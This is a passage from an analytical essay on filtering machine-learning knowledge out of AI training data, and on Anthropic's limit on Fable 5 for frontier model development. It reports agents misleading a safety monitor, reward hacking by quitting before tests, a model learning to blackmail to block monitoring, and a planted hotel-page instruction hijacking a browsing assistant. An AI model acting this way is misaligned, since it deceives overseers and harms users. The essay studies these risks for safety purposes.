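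The gap would widen as models improve. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, describes what happens when only part of a job gets faster. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest doesn't change, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

In the table, the ignorant model gives no help with choosing questions, designing experiments or interpreting results, which together take 40 of the 100 days, so *p* is 0.6. Even if the other steps took no time, research would be at most 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 times as fast as without AI. An informed model would not have this limit if it learned to do those steps too. If OpenAI reached its 2028 target and its automated researcher finished the project in 10 days, a developer with an ignorant model would still need at least 40 days. The loss is moderate today but could become very large in a few years, unless a much more capable model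 worked out the missing knowledge from its own experiments.

The developer could give the ignorant model papers and textbooks when it needs them. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some evidence of how much this matters. Before the research agents in that study began work, four other agents wrote a shared survey of the relevant literature. Without the survey, the final score was 20.7% instead of 29.4%, while removing internet access made no detectable difference. Each condition had only one run, so the numbers are rough. These agents already knew machine learning, and a model that didn't would presumably need such a survey even more.

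Like web search, though, such a survey restores much of the knowledge the filter removed. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August, according to Mint. If they all had to read up on machine learning first, the company would have gone to the trouble of filtering and still lost most of the protection where its models have the most access to their successors.

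### Safety research is part of the loss

Some of the research a developer would lose is on making AI safe. Chen, Wen and Kirchner studied how well agents can already do such research. They chose ten ways models misbehave, such as deception, agreeing with a user's false belief, and complying with a disguised harmful request. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel to find a training method to fix the behaviour in a small open model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and the search could last up to 48 hours.

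The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 on a test had closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five tests. That mean is zero if any one test shows no improvement, so they had to improve the model on every test. The evaluation also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

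For all ten problems, the top method improved behaviour on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On seven of the problems, the agents were compared with 28 researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety and each spent up to eight hours devising a method for one problem. The agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, and each agent cost roughly $4 an hour, against $150 for a researcher. Chen, Wen and Kirchner point out that this comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts.

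In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had brought that version to 65% on an audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. Developers hope automated safety research will work this way, with today's model helping to make its successor safe. But the method only works for problems that someone can already measure. Deciding whether a capable model is hiding its goals is more like the open-ended questions on which Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed.

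A model at the middle grade could do little of this. The agents relied heavily on published machine learning work, and 95% of their methods for reducing power-seeking used preference optimisation, a standard technique that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

A model filtered at the narrow grade could still run the addition experiment, speed up training code and use preference optimisation, but it would lack the knowledge of safety tests and oversight methods needed to design a new test for deception or improve a monitoring system. The narrow filter therefore weakens part of safety research while leaving research that makes models more capable almost unaffected. The developer could put the missing papers in the prompt only for safety projects that need them, which would expose far fewer agents to the papers than training on them would.

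Some of the agents tried to cheat, which is one reason to accept that loss. Chen, Wen and Kirchner confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the monitor that reviewed its plans. One agent, considering a forbidden plan, reasoned that "I can defend it as a generic pressure pattern". None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. Filtering the training text would probably not have prevented the cheating, because the agents' instructions included the rules that the monitor enforced.

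### A cost or a benefit?

People who agree on everything so far can still disagree about whether losing research automation is bad. OpenAI gives the usual reasons for wanting it, which are that it could make advanced AI cheaper for everyone, help solve alignment, and produce defences against dangerous AI systems. On this view, which investors may well share, research automation is the most valuable thing a model can do for its developer, and losing it is the main objection to filtering.

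The argument that this loss is a benefit draws on worries the same companies have published. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to safely reach fully self-improving AI, and that it can't assume safety work will keep pace. Anthropic is concerned that rare faults in today's models could compound as the models build their successors, and it thinks an effective slowdown would probably be good for the world. A model that is bad at AI research would slow self-improvement directly. Some of the benefit would come before AI research is fully automated, because AI could greatly accelerate the research before then. METR thought Anthropic had missed this possibility in its risk report.

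The disagreement became political in September 2026. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation and a broader slowdown, while OpenAI's Sam Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that companies would pace themselves safely. President Trump dismissed the fears as "a hoax".

In a sample week in July, Anthropic spent about 6% of its AI research computing on safety, and about 12% of the part used for research that AI itself carried out. The Business Times notes that this is a conservative count, because work that helped safety and capability equally was counted as capability work. If the 12% is about right, training models to know nothing about machine learning would prevent about seven times as much other AI-driven research as safety research. Someone who thinks the other research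 is dangerous will find that a good exchange, but someone who thinks a few safety results will decide whether the next models are controllable may not, particularly if rivals continue the other research.

Rivals would probably carry on. Suppose five equally productive companies all work at 1.8 times their speed without AI, and one of them falls to 1.3 times by adopting an ignorant model. Their combined speed falls by less than 6%. If that company wasn't in the lead, the most advanced models arrive no later than before. Anthropic likewise argues that a pause by a single company would change who is in front but accomplish much less than a joint pause. It also warns that everyone could end up less safe if a slowdown lets the least cautious developers catch up.

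Even inside one company, the work may move to other models. In August, OpenAI restricted its new Astra model to more secure research environments because of the model's possible hacking abilities. Over the following week, in the training work OpenAI analysed, the computing its researchers gave to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but increased use for other models made up about 85% of the drop. A company whose new model lacked knowledge of machine learning could likewise use an older model that had it. Its research would slow only to the extent that the older model was worse, unless it retired that model too.

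The size of any slowdown also depends on which abilities drive AI progress. Kirgis and colleagues cite a report by Cunningham and others at the Elasticity Institute that distinguishes broad abilities from narrow ones and considers what happens if AI speeds up only the narrow ones. If progress depends mainly on choosing good questions and interpreting results, a model that knows nothing about machine learning would lack the abilities that matter most. Anthropic argues instead that most progress is incremental and comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. A model with strong general engineering skills could still help with much of that work, so its ignorance of machine learning would slow progress less than supporters hope.

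The loss seems mostly harmful to a company acting alone, because the company gives up a large advantage and the field hardly slows. The balance changes if the leading developers agree to slow down together. They could do that without filtering any data, by ordering their staff not to use models for certain research, and OpenAI has already chosen to pause some of its training. But a company can reverse an order in an afternoon, while getting a model with the missing knowledge takes a new pretraining run or a good deal of further training. Outsiders could also test the model's knowledge of machine learning, although the test wouldn't cover any other models the company had kept.

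## What an assistant does with knowledge of itself

Few users ask an assistant to do AI research, but many depend on what it knows about itself. They might ask whether they are talking to a person, whether the assistant can listen to a recording, or whether it will remember the conversation tomorrow. A developer can put some of these facts in the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before the user's first message, but an ML-ignorant model would still lack the self-knowledge that a few lines of instructions can't replace.

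### Telling people that it is an AI

Suppose a customer asks the accounting firm's support chatbot, "Am I talking to a real person?" A model trained mostly on text written by people might well answer yes. One line in the system prompt ("You are an AI system, not a human") should be enough to get a truthful answer. Background knowledge helps more with follow-up questions, such as whether the chatbot can get annoyed. A model without knowledge of machine learning could still draw on what philosophers have written about minds and animals, but it would have missed most of the debate about AI.

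Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires companies to design AI systems so that people know when they are dealing with one, unless this is obvious. The article applies from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Amendments in 2026 delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but did not change the substance of the transparency duties, according to the law firm Goodwin's client note *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The only grace period, until 2 December 2026, is for machine-readable marks on the output of systems that were already on the market.

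This duty applies to the product, not the model inside it, so other parts of the product can meet much of the duty. In its guidelines on the article, the European Commission (2026) lets companies choose their own method and explains what it expects in different situations.

| Situation | What the guidelines expect | Could software around the model do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone opens a chat | Usually one prominent notice | Yes, with a banner |
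| Someone asks whether it is an AI, or seems confused about this | Disclosure at that point | Yes, if the software can detect the question or confusion |
| Someone uses a companion app, or a chatbot for health or financial advice | Probably reminders as well | Yes, with a timer |
| An agent emails or phones someone | Disclosure that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting | Partly, with a label on emails and a recorded opening on calls |
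| A professional developer uses a coding assistant sold only to professionals | Nothing, because it is obvious | Not needed |

The interface alone could therefore meet the duty for a simple chatbot, though a line in the system prompt is an easier way to handle direct questions. Agents are harder, because a company may not know in advance whom they will contact. Under the guidelines, such an agent should be "designed at the architecture level, and instructed, to disclose itself", so someone has to tell the model that it is an AI. According to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the guidelines apply only after formal adoption in all EU languages, but the legal duty already applies.

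None of this requires the model to understand machine learning. Under the guidelines, "this system uses LLMs" is insufficient by itself, because it doesn't explain what the technology means for the user. But the line in the system prompt does reveal that the model is an AI, which is part of the first item on Millidge's longer list. To hide this too, a developer would need separate software to catch the question, show the notice, and delete both before the model next read the conversation. That seems like a lot of work to hide a fact that a capable model could probably guess.

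### Judging what it can do

Suppose a user uploads a recording of a meeting and asks for minutes by email on Friday, but the assistant can't process audio or act after the conversation ends. If its system prompt includes these limits, a model that knows nothing about machine learning can decline just as well as an informed one. Tasks that the model can attempt but may fail, such as fixing a bug in a large program, are harder to judge, and a short prompt can't list them all.

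Informed models are not very good at predicting their own success either. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had models estimate their chance of success on 1,140 Python tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident, although most were somewhat better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this distinction, except in the Claude family.

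In another experiment, the models could accept or decline each of nine work contracts in a series. They earned $1 for a success and lost $1 for a failure, and the researchers chose tasks so that each model could solve about half. Accepting everything would earn nothing on average, while perfect judgement would earn 50 cents per contract. An overconfident model that gives itself a 70% chance on a task where its true chance is 40% will accept and lose 20 cents on average.

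Each model received the results of its earlier contracts. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 had the same kind of feedback but barely changed its behaviour and roughly broke even.

Longer tasks did not help most models judge themselves. When Barkan and colleagues gave models up to 70 tool calls to repair real software, all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports a larger error in agents that had already finished. In the worst case, a Gemini model predicted a 77% success rate when the true rate was 22%.

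These results suggest that training on text about AI teaches a model little about its own abilities, though newer models may do better. One reason could be that the text describes older models. A model trained in 2026 was trained on many articles about what 2023 models couldn't do, but none about itself. A record of its own recent successes and failures is probably more useful, and an ML-ignorant model could learn from that too. I therefore expect the loss here to be small, although neither study compared informed models with ignorant ones.

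### Managing limited space

A model can refer to only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Suppose an agent with a window of 200,000 tokens has to compare 60 leases of 5,000 tokens each. The window has room for only 40 leases, so the last 20 won't fit. An agent that understands this will write a short note on each lease as it goes, instead of relying on being able to look back.

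Even informed models get these figures from software. According to Anthropic's developer page *Context windows*, Claude Sonnet 5 and three older models receive their total budget at the start and an update after each tool call. Newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and later, don't get these messages automatically, but a developer can give them an explicit budget. Anthropic also offers a service that summarises the earlier parts of a long conversation when space runs short.

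Background knowledge still helps a model decide what to do with the figures. For example, accuracy falls as the context window fills, so loading all the leases can be a mistake even when they fit. But two or three sentences in the system prompt could explain this without mentioning neural networks. Tools don't require knowledge of machine learning either, since each comes with a description of what it does and when to use it.

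### Instructions planted in a web page

An assistant that browses the web will sometimes come across text written to hijack it. Suppose a user asks for the cheapest hotel in Lisbon, and one page contains a hidden instruction for AI assistants to send the user's past bookings to a certain address. The developer can use the system prompt to tell the model to take instructions only from the user and the developer, and to treat everything on a web page as information.

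An ignorant model has read about forged letters and confidence tricks, which should help it apply this rule. It might do worse when an attacker imitates a system prompt's format or claims to be the company that built it. A model that knows how developers assemble prompts can tell that a real system prompt wouldn't appear in the middle of a hotel listing.

The developer could teach this in post-training with examples of attacks. The model would learn from them that people try to manipulate AI systems, but not much about how the developer checks it for deception. At the narrow grade, the main risk is that an imprecise filter removes useful warnings about such attacks along with the text about safety tests.

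### Other agents and the prompts they need

Suppose an agent preparing a tax return asks three other agents to check its arithmetic, and all three approve. If each misses a mistake 20% of the time, independently of the others, all three will miss it only 0.8% of the time. But if they are copies of the same model, they may miss the same mistakes, and all three could miss it close to 20% of the time. A model that assumes the checkers are three human colleagues would trust their agreement too much. A developer can add one sentence to the prompt saying that the agents are copies and tend to make the same mistakes, though the model then also learns something about AI systems.

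Writing prompts for other models depends more on background knowledge. Suppose the accounting firm wants instructions for a model that sorts incoming letters into eight categories. A model that knows nothing about machine learning could write them as it would for a new employee, describing each category and giving a few examples. These instructions would mostly work, but they might not cover letters that fit no category, because a new employee would ask about those. The sorting model may pick a category instead. The instructions might also leave out an exact answer format, which a program may need even though an employee's manager would not.

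The ignorant model could find these problems by trying its instructions on fifty letters and correcting them, or by reading a guide to writing prompts, but either takes time. The loss matters more as agents split up their own work, because they then constantly write prompts that no user asked for.

### What tests of self-knowledge measure

Researchers built the Situational Awareness Dataset (2024) to measure this kind of knowledge directly. It has over 13,000 questions in seven categories and tests both question answering and instruction following, as described in *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025). According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), scores correlate moderately with those on MMLU, a broad academic test, so the dataset may partly measure general ability.

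That review describes the later evidence as conflicting. Three studies found that models could describe their training or recognise that they were being tested. But models failed situational awareness tasks in a restricted environment in a 2025 study by Phuong and colleagues, which the review describes as well designed. The positive results are also hard to interpret, because a model may recognise a public test only from having memorised the test, or may describe its own behaviour with a stock phrase.

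For everyday use, it hardly matters whether a model has memorised a fact about itself or inferred it, since "I can't process sound" is equally helpful either way. But a filter can remove the facts a model would memorise, while leaving other clues that it is a language model. *Taken out of context* (2023) suggests that a model could notice that its training text covers only a small part of the places and times in which people have used language, which would make sense if it were a language model. Its training data may also contain text written by other models, much of which doesn't mention AI and so would pass through the filter.

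Tice and colleagues have released their models, so someone could test the filtered and unfiltered versions on the Situational Awareness Dataset and compare the scores. This would be an easy way to find out how much self-knowledge the filter removed, though models this small may do badly with or without filtering.

### Could ignorance make a model behave worse?

Reward hacking means scoring well on a task without doing it. Suppose a model in reinforcement learning has to write a program that sorts dates, but an error in the tests makes every correct program fail. In one attempt, it writes a program that quits before the tests run, and the checking software counts this as a pass. Training then makes the trick more likely. A model with knowledge of machine learning may have learned that AI researchers consider this cheating, while a model without that knowledge may treat it as a normal way to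 finish the job.

A commenter in a forum discussion of Tice's paper used this to object to filtering. The commenter expected a model trained without AI discourse to behave better at first and, having never read about reward hacking, to try it less often. But because training rewards are always imperfect, the model would probably discover some hacks eventually. It would then be less likely to correct itself, and more likely to become misaligned as training rewarded those hacks. The commenter's underlying concern was that the filter removes most of the information about whether people would approve of an AI's action.

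Tice and colleagues make a related point about filtering. Their invented documents about good AIs often show the AI considering a harmful action and then rejecting it. The filtered model had seen almost nothing about how AIs behave when the stakes are high, so it probably didn't know the considerations involved. They compare this with studies in which some toxic text in pretraining led to safer models, apparently because the models learned to represent what they should avoid.

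Their experiments provide little direct support for the objection. They trained all their main models on harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, and every model became misaligned on unrelated subjects. No version was consistently better than the others, so filtering gave no protection but did no clear harm. However, a filtered model can still learn from ordinary text what is wrong with bad medical advice. Reward hacking could be different, but the team did not use reinforcement learning.

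Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, came closer. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, and gave it hints about how to cheat. The model learned to hack and also became misaligned in other settings, including one where it had the chance to use blackmail to stop the introduction of a monitoring system. When the training prompt said that hacking was acceptable, the model still hacked, but it was about as well behaved elsewhere as models that had never learned to. (Another group found no measurable benefit from such prompts on the models it tested.)

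They then tried to teach the same message through text. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Afterwards, its answers were favorable to hacking, and it learned to hack faster. But it ended up more misaligned than models that had hacked without the documents or the prompt, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined measure across its training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those models.

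These results could support either side. The harm seems to depend on what the model associates with hacking. An ordinary model has read that badly behaved AIs cheat, so learning to cheat may lead it to behave badly in other ways too. A model that had never read this might hack without otherwise becoming worse, the opposite of what the commenter predicted. But it would still have read about people who cheat in exams and sport, and might make the same connection. Jose and Stastny also found that documents could steer the result of later training when they created a new association, but not reliably when they had to override an old one. An ignorant model might therefore be easier to teach, if the developer supplied the documents.

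The usual reply to the objection is that a filter can be narrow. Tice and colleagues suggest combining methods by adding examples of good behaviour, giving existing discussion of misalignment better context, and removing only especially harmful material. They note that detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning could help the model infer when someone is watching. A developer could keep an explanation of why quitting before the tests is cheating and drop the part about how engineers detect it. Many documents contain both, so the developer would have to filter or rewrite individual passages.

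I think this reply works for the narrow grade but not for the middle one, where the filter also removes the explanation of what is wrong with the trick. A developer could partly make up for this with examples from outside AI. For instance, a model could learn the principle from the case of an electrician who disables the inspector's meter instead of fixing the wiring. But an author on Tice's paper also said in the forum discussion that they did not expect to recommend filtering out AI discourse, because they thought it would make models much worse at reasoning about AI, and so at advising policymakers and the public about its risks.

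Researchers could test the objection by training an unfiltered model, a narrowly filtered one and a middle-grade one on the same exploitable programming problems. They would need to run each several times and compare the models at the same rate of hacking, because a model that hacks less may look better for that reason alone. If the commenter is right, the middle-grade model will start hacking later but behave worse in other settings once it hacks as often as the others. If it still behaves well in those settings, its ignorance has protected it. Researchers could add a fourth model, with middle-grade filtering plus the electrician and similar examples, to test whether a developer can teach the principle without the subject.

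## What happened when Anthropic limited help with building language models

No major AI company sells an ML-ignorant model, so nobody knows how customers would react to one. The closest thing to a market test began on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that made it less useful for building the most advanced language models. The safeguard limited only the help Fable 5 gave, since the model had learned about machine learning like any other.

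### The limit in the system card

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners because it thought the model's skills in hacking and biology were too dangerous to release without restrictions. It released Fable 5 to everyone, with classifiers that screened for requests in those fields and for distillation, in which someone uses one model's output to train another. When a classifier flagged a request in the Claude app, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic calls this transfer a fallback.

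The launch announcement described these safeguards but left out another, which appeared only in section 1.5 of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a 319-page document on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic has since rewritten the section, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), a forum post from the day after the release, quotes the original in full.

The safeguard applied to "frontier LLM development", which the card said included pretraining pipelines (the systems that prepare text and feed it to a model in training), distributed training infrastructure (the software that lets many chips train one model together) and the design of ML accelerators (chips made for machine learning). Anthropic said that recent models could now speed up their own development. It worried about accelerating AI in general, and especially about helping other developers build systems as risky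 as its own without equally good safeguards, though it was unsure how serious these risks were. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but such a ban mostly restrains companies that intend to obey it, and Anthropic wanted to avoid helping companies that would ignore it.

Before the public had used the model, Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. This implies that the safeguard would affect a much larger share of those organisations' requests. If 0.1% of organisations accounted for all the affected traffic and each sent an average number of requests, the safeguard would affect 30% of their requests. If each sent ten times the average, it would affect 3%.

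Unlike the other safeguards, this one was invisible to users. Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less effective in one of three ways. It could change the prompt before it reached the model, add a steering vector (a pattern of numbers that pushes the model's internal signals in a chosen direction), or use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour by training a small number of parameters.

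### Anger at the secrecy and anger at the loss

Researchers found the paragraph within hours, and many were furious. According to the forum post, they objected both to Anthropic withholding its best model's help from AI research and to its doing so secretly.

The secrecy affected far more people than the limit was meant to affect. When Fable gave a poor answer about a training script, users couldn't tell whether the cause was the safeguard or an ordinary mistake. Hardly any of the safety researchers the post's author talked to could work out whether their projects would trigger the safeguard, so they were very reluctant to use Fable. Users also couldn't complain about false alarms they never saw. Complaints had helped Anthropic improve its earlier filters, and without them it would have less reason and less information to improve this one. Anthropic could also widen the limit later without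 outsiders clearly noticing.

Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, was one of the angriest critics. But in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* he accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use visible filters for hacking and biology, even if they frustrated people. His main objection was that a model which becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned", and he asked why Anthropic hadn't used a classifier and a fallback for AI research too. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, also stressed the secrecy. According to Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, some researchers worried that they had paid for answers that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. (Engadget also reports that the documentation didn't disclose the restriction, which is wrong, although the launch announcement omitted it.)

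Other critics objected to the loss of capability itself. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI. Howard argued that Anthropic was using its top model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would keep advancing and the imbalance of power would grow. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, thought the policy would slow research that used AI to study diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's. The system card described a much narrower target, but Neyshabur was also objecting to a general trend of a few companies keeping the most useful abilities for themselves.

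Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog on AI, defended the limit in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He argued that Anthropic had legitimate reasons not to want others to develop frontier models with Fable, even if the motive was partly competitive, but he thought the secrecy was a serious mistake. The forum post was more critical of the policy but offered a possible reason for hiding it. People who attack safeguards often try thousands of prompts and use each refusal to improve the next attempt, which is much harder if the only sign of failure is a slightly worse answer. But if secrecy works so well, the post added, it is strange that Anthropic didn't use it against hacking, where misuse seems more dangerous.

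Commenters also disagreed about whether secrecy would have stopped the intended targets. One thought that Chinese developers would need only a few hours to learn to recognise the weakened answers, while ordinary users would remain unaware of them. Another replied that recognising them might be hard for a developer who had never seen the full-strength model do AI research.

These reactions came mostly from prominent people in AI, who are more likely than other customers to build models and to post about it. They show that the policy angered a group Anthropic cares about, but not how many customers used Fable less.

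### The visible fallback and its price

Anthropic backed down the day after the release, in an announcement that Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* dates to late on Wednesday evening. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as flagged requests about hacking and biology already did. Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and published a revised system card on 11 June.

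Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces Anthropic's explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. The company said an invisible safeguard can have a narrower target, which let it release Fable quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic told Goldman that users might now see more false positives.

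False flags can outnumber correct ones, as they can when a developer filters a corpus. If three requests in 10,000 concern frontier development, a classifier that catches all of them but also flags one in every 1,000 of the rest will produce about ten false flags for every three correct ones. The revised card no longer contains the 0.03% estimate, which described the narrower, invisible safeguard, so the visible one may well have flagged a larger share of traffic.

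The change settled most of the anger about the secrecy, but people were still angry about losing the help. Lambert praised Anthropic for acting quickly but said this did not fully repair the broken trust. Willison was glad the refusals were now visible but said it would be much better to drop the whole category of refusals.

Fable 5 became unavailable only days after its release, before anyone could see how customers responded to the new arrangement. Techzine's *US blocks Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the US government ordered Anthropic to block both models for people who were not US citizens, because of a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards). The order led to a complete block. Fable 5 was available again by August at the latest, but figures for its first weeks would reflect the block as well as the limit on AI research.

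### How the limit has changed since June

Anthropic has kept the limit and extended it to a second model. Its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, which also covers the newer Fable 5.1, describes "a narrow set" of tasks. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, also from Anthropic, confirms that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, has similar classifiers. The older Opus 5 does not have them.

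| Model and date | Examples of limited tasks | What happens to a flagged request | Does the user know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 9 June | Pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure, accelerator design | Fable gives a less effective answer | No |
| Fable 5, revised card of 11 June | The same three | Opus 4.8 answers | Yes |
| Fable 5 and 5.1, September | Distributed training infrastructure, accelerator design, kernels for certain non-standard chips | An Opus model answers | Yes |
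| Opus 5.5, September | Kernels for certain ML accelerators | Opus 5 answers | Yes |

A kernel here is a small program that carries out one calculation on a chip, such as multiplying two matrices. Companies that want to train models on chips other than Nvidia's often have to write many of their own kernels. Pretraining pipelines are no longer on the list, which suggests that Anthropic narrowed the limit. But the listed tasks are only examples, so Fable might still not help with some pipelines.

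The last two columns of the table show what happens in Anthropic's own apps. If app users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. A program that sends a flagged request through the API gets a refusal with a reason, unless its developer has set up a fallback.

Other large developers don't seem to have announced a similar limit on building language models. In June, Understanding AI judged that Fable's filters as a whole were almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model. OpenAI had also restricted access to some of its models, but only to versions specialised in cybersecurity. A customer who wants help with an accelerator can therefore go to a competitor, and the limit slows rivals only to the extent that Claude is better than the alternatives.

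### What outside researchers ran into

Kyle O'Brien's lab, Geodesic Research, pretrains models for safety research. He reported that Fable set up and monitored training runs without trouble, but fell back when he asked for ambitious improvements to the lab's computing infrastructure, especially when it had to analyse GPU profiling traces.

A profiling trace records what each chip is doing from moment to moment, and engineers use it to find wasted time. Each run in the filtering study by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 chip hours. If a trace showed that the chips spent 15% of that time waiting for data, removing the wait with better code would save about 3,000 hours per run. A lab with a small budget could use those hours to repeat its experiments.

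The same analysis would also help a company training a frontier model, and the trace doesn't show whether its owner studies safety or wants to compete with Anthropic. O'Brien said this was the first time the limit might materially affect his safety research, but he didn't yet know how much worse Opus would be at the task.

He has not left Claude over it. In another comment, he said Claude was generally so good that putting up with its safeguards was less trouble than using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. His team had also built many of its own tools around Claude and didn't know whether they would work well with another model. His lab is only one customer, but it is the kind the limit affects most, and its reasons for staying probably apply to others.

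A commenter on the forum post was using Fable to check potentially incorrect mathematics in a published machine-learning preprint when it switched to Opus 4.8. This looks like a false alarm, since the preprint was already public and the task had little to do with training infrastructure. The commenter found the work high-quality and would not have noticed the switch without the message.

One flagged request can affect the rest of a long job. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so an agent can trigger one by opening a document its user has never seen. The conversation then stays on the Opus model until the user switches back, and the same material may trigger the classifier again. Anthropic charges for requests flagged as frontier development even when it blocks them before any answer appears, to make attacks on the classifiers more expensive.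 It says frontier development is one of the three categories with the fewest false positives, but it gives no rate.

Security and biology organisations can apply for verification to use some models with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's help pages mention no equivalent for AI research, so a safety lab has to accept the fallback, reword its requests or report a mistake.

### How different an ignorant model would be

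A flagged user still gets an answer from a model that knows machine learning. At Fable 5's release, Anthropic's Dianne Na Penn told Fortune that it scored 10 to 20 points higher than Opus 4.8 and other frontier models. The gap may differ for training infrastructure, but the user loses only the difference between two models that both know the field. A model that knew nothing about machine learning would lose much more capability at this kind of work, since even Opus 4.8 is good enough to run the automated safety research described earlier.

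The limit also covers only a small part of what a middle-grade filter would affect. By the earlier estimates, 17% to 35% of conversations concern programming, and a tenth of those would involve the missing subjects, which is 1.7% to 3.5% of all conversations. That is roughly 60 to 120 times the 0.03% of traffic given in the system card, although conversations and traffic are not quite the same unit. This estimate also leaves out people who ask about AI news or want advice on which AI product to buy. The accounting firm in the earlier examples could build its chatbot and fine-tune its small model with Fable and probably never see a fallback.

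Anthropic's own staff could still use the full model, which Howard complained about. The company could therefore limit outsiders without losing the model's help with its own research, which is probably the biggest loss a developer of an ignorant model would face. Anthropic may even have gained from the limit, if it slowed rivals' progress. That possible gain makes the extension to Opus 5.5 harder to interpret. Anthropic probably would not have repeated the policy if it had driven away many valuable customers, but a stronger competitive position could also have made up for some lost sales.

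The case is evidence about demand from outside Anthropic for one kind of help. Anthropic could measure that demand by checking whether organisations whose requests it flagged later spent less on Claude than similar organisations it never flagged. It has not published such a comparison.

The anger at the secrecy may also be relevant to an ignorant model. Its users would see no notice when the missing knowledge mattered, even though the developer could openly announce that it had filtered the training data and nobody would be weakening individual answers on purpose. The keyword rules for sorting the accounting firm's complaints would look like a complete answer, just as Fable's weakened answers were supposed to. The firm could not learn from a general warning on the product page that this answer was affected.

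The developer could use a classifier, as Anthropic did, to send such requests to an informed model, with a notice. The classifier would have to detect requests that machine learning could help with even when they don't mention it, which is harder than detecting a question about training infrastructure. The developer would also have to keep an informed model available, and customers who often needed it might wonder why they shouldn't use it for everything.

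## Training an uninformed model and an informed one side by side

Anthropic's fallback works because the company has a second model to send requests to. A developer of an ML-ignorant model could also keep an informed one and use it only for work that needs the missing knowledge, above all AI research. This is the main reply to the objection that ignorance sacrifices too much capability, since the developer would still have a model that can do the research. The added burden would mostly be extra training.

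### Teaching the subject after the tests

Millidge made this proposal in 2023 in *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*, in answer to the objection that AI research assistants need to have read the alignment literature. He suggested leaving that literature out of pretraining and screening the resulting model with whatever safety tests exist. The developer would fine-tune the model on alignment research only once convinced that it was safe, and would monitor the process very carefully. He thought a research assistant would probably need some specialised training anyway.

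The ignorant model has to come first because, as Rathi and Radford note, a capability is extremely hard to remove once a model has it. This order should also make the tests more informative, because a model with a bad goal has less reason to hide it if it doesn't know that developers test for bad goals.

A model that passes the tests could still become unsafe as it learns, but the developer can repeat the tests along the way. Suppose the model takes a forbidden shortcut in 6% of tests until it reads about how developers catch cheating, and in 1% afterwards. It may have learned to behave better or to recognise a test. The developer can't tell which from the scores alone, but the timing of the drop is a warning they would probably miss if the model had read everything from the start.

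### Two full runs or one late branch

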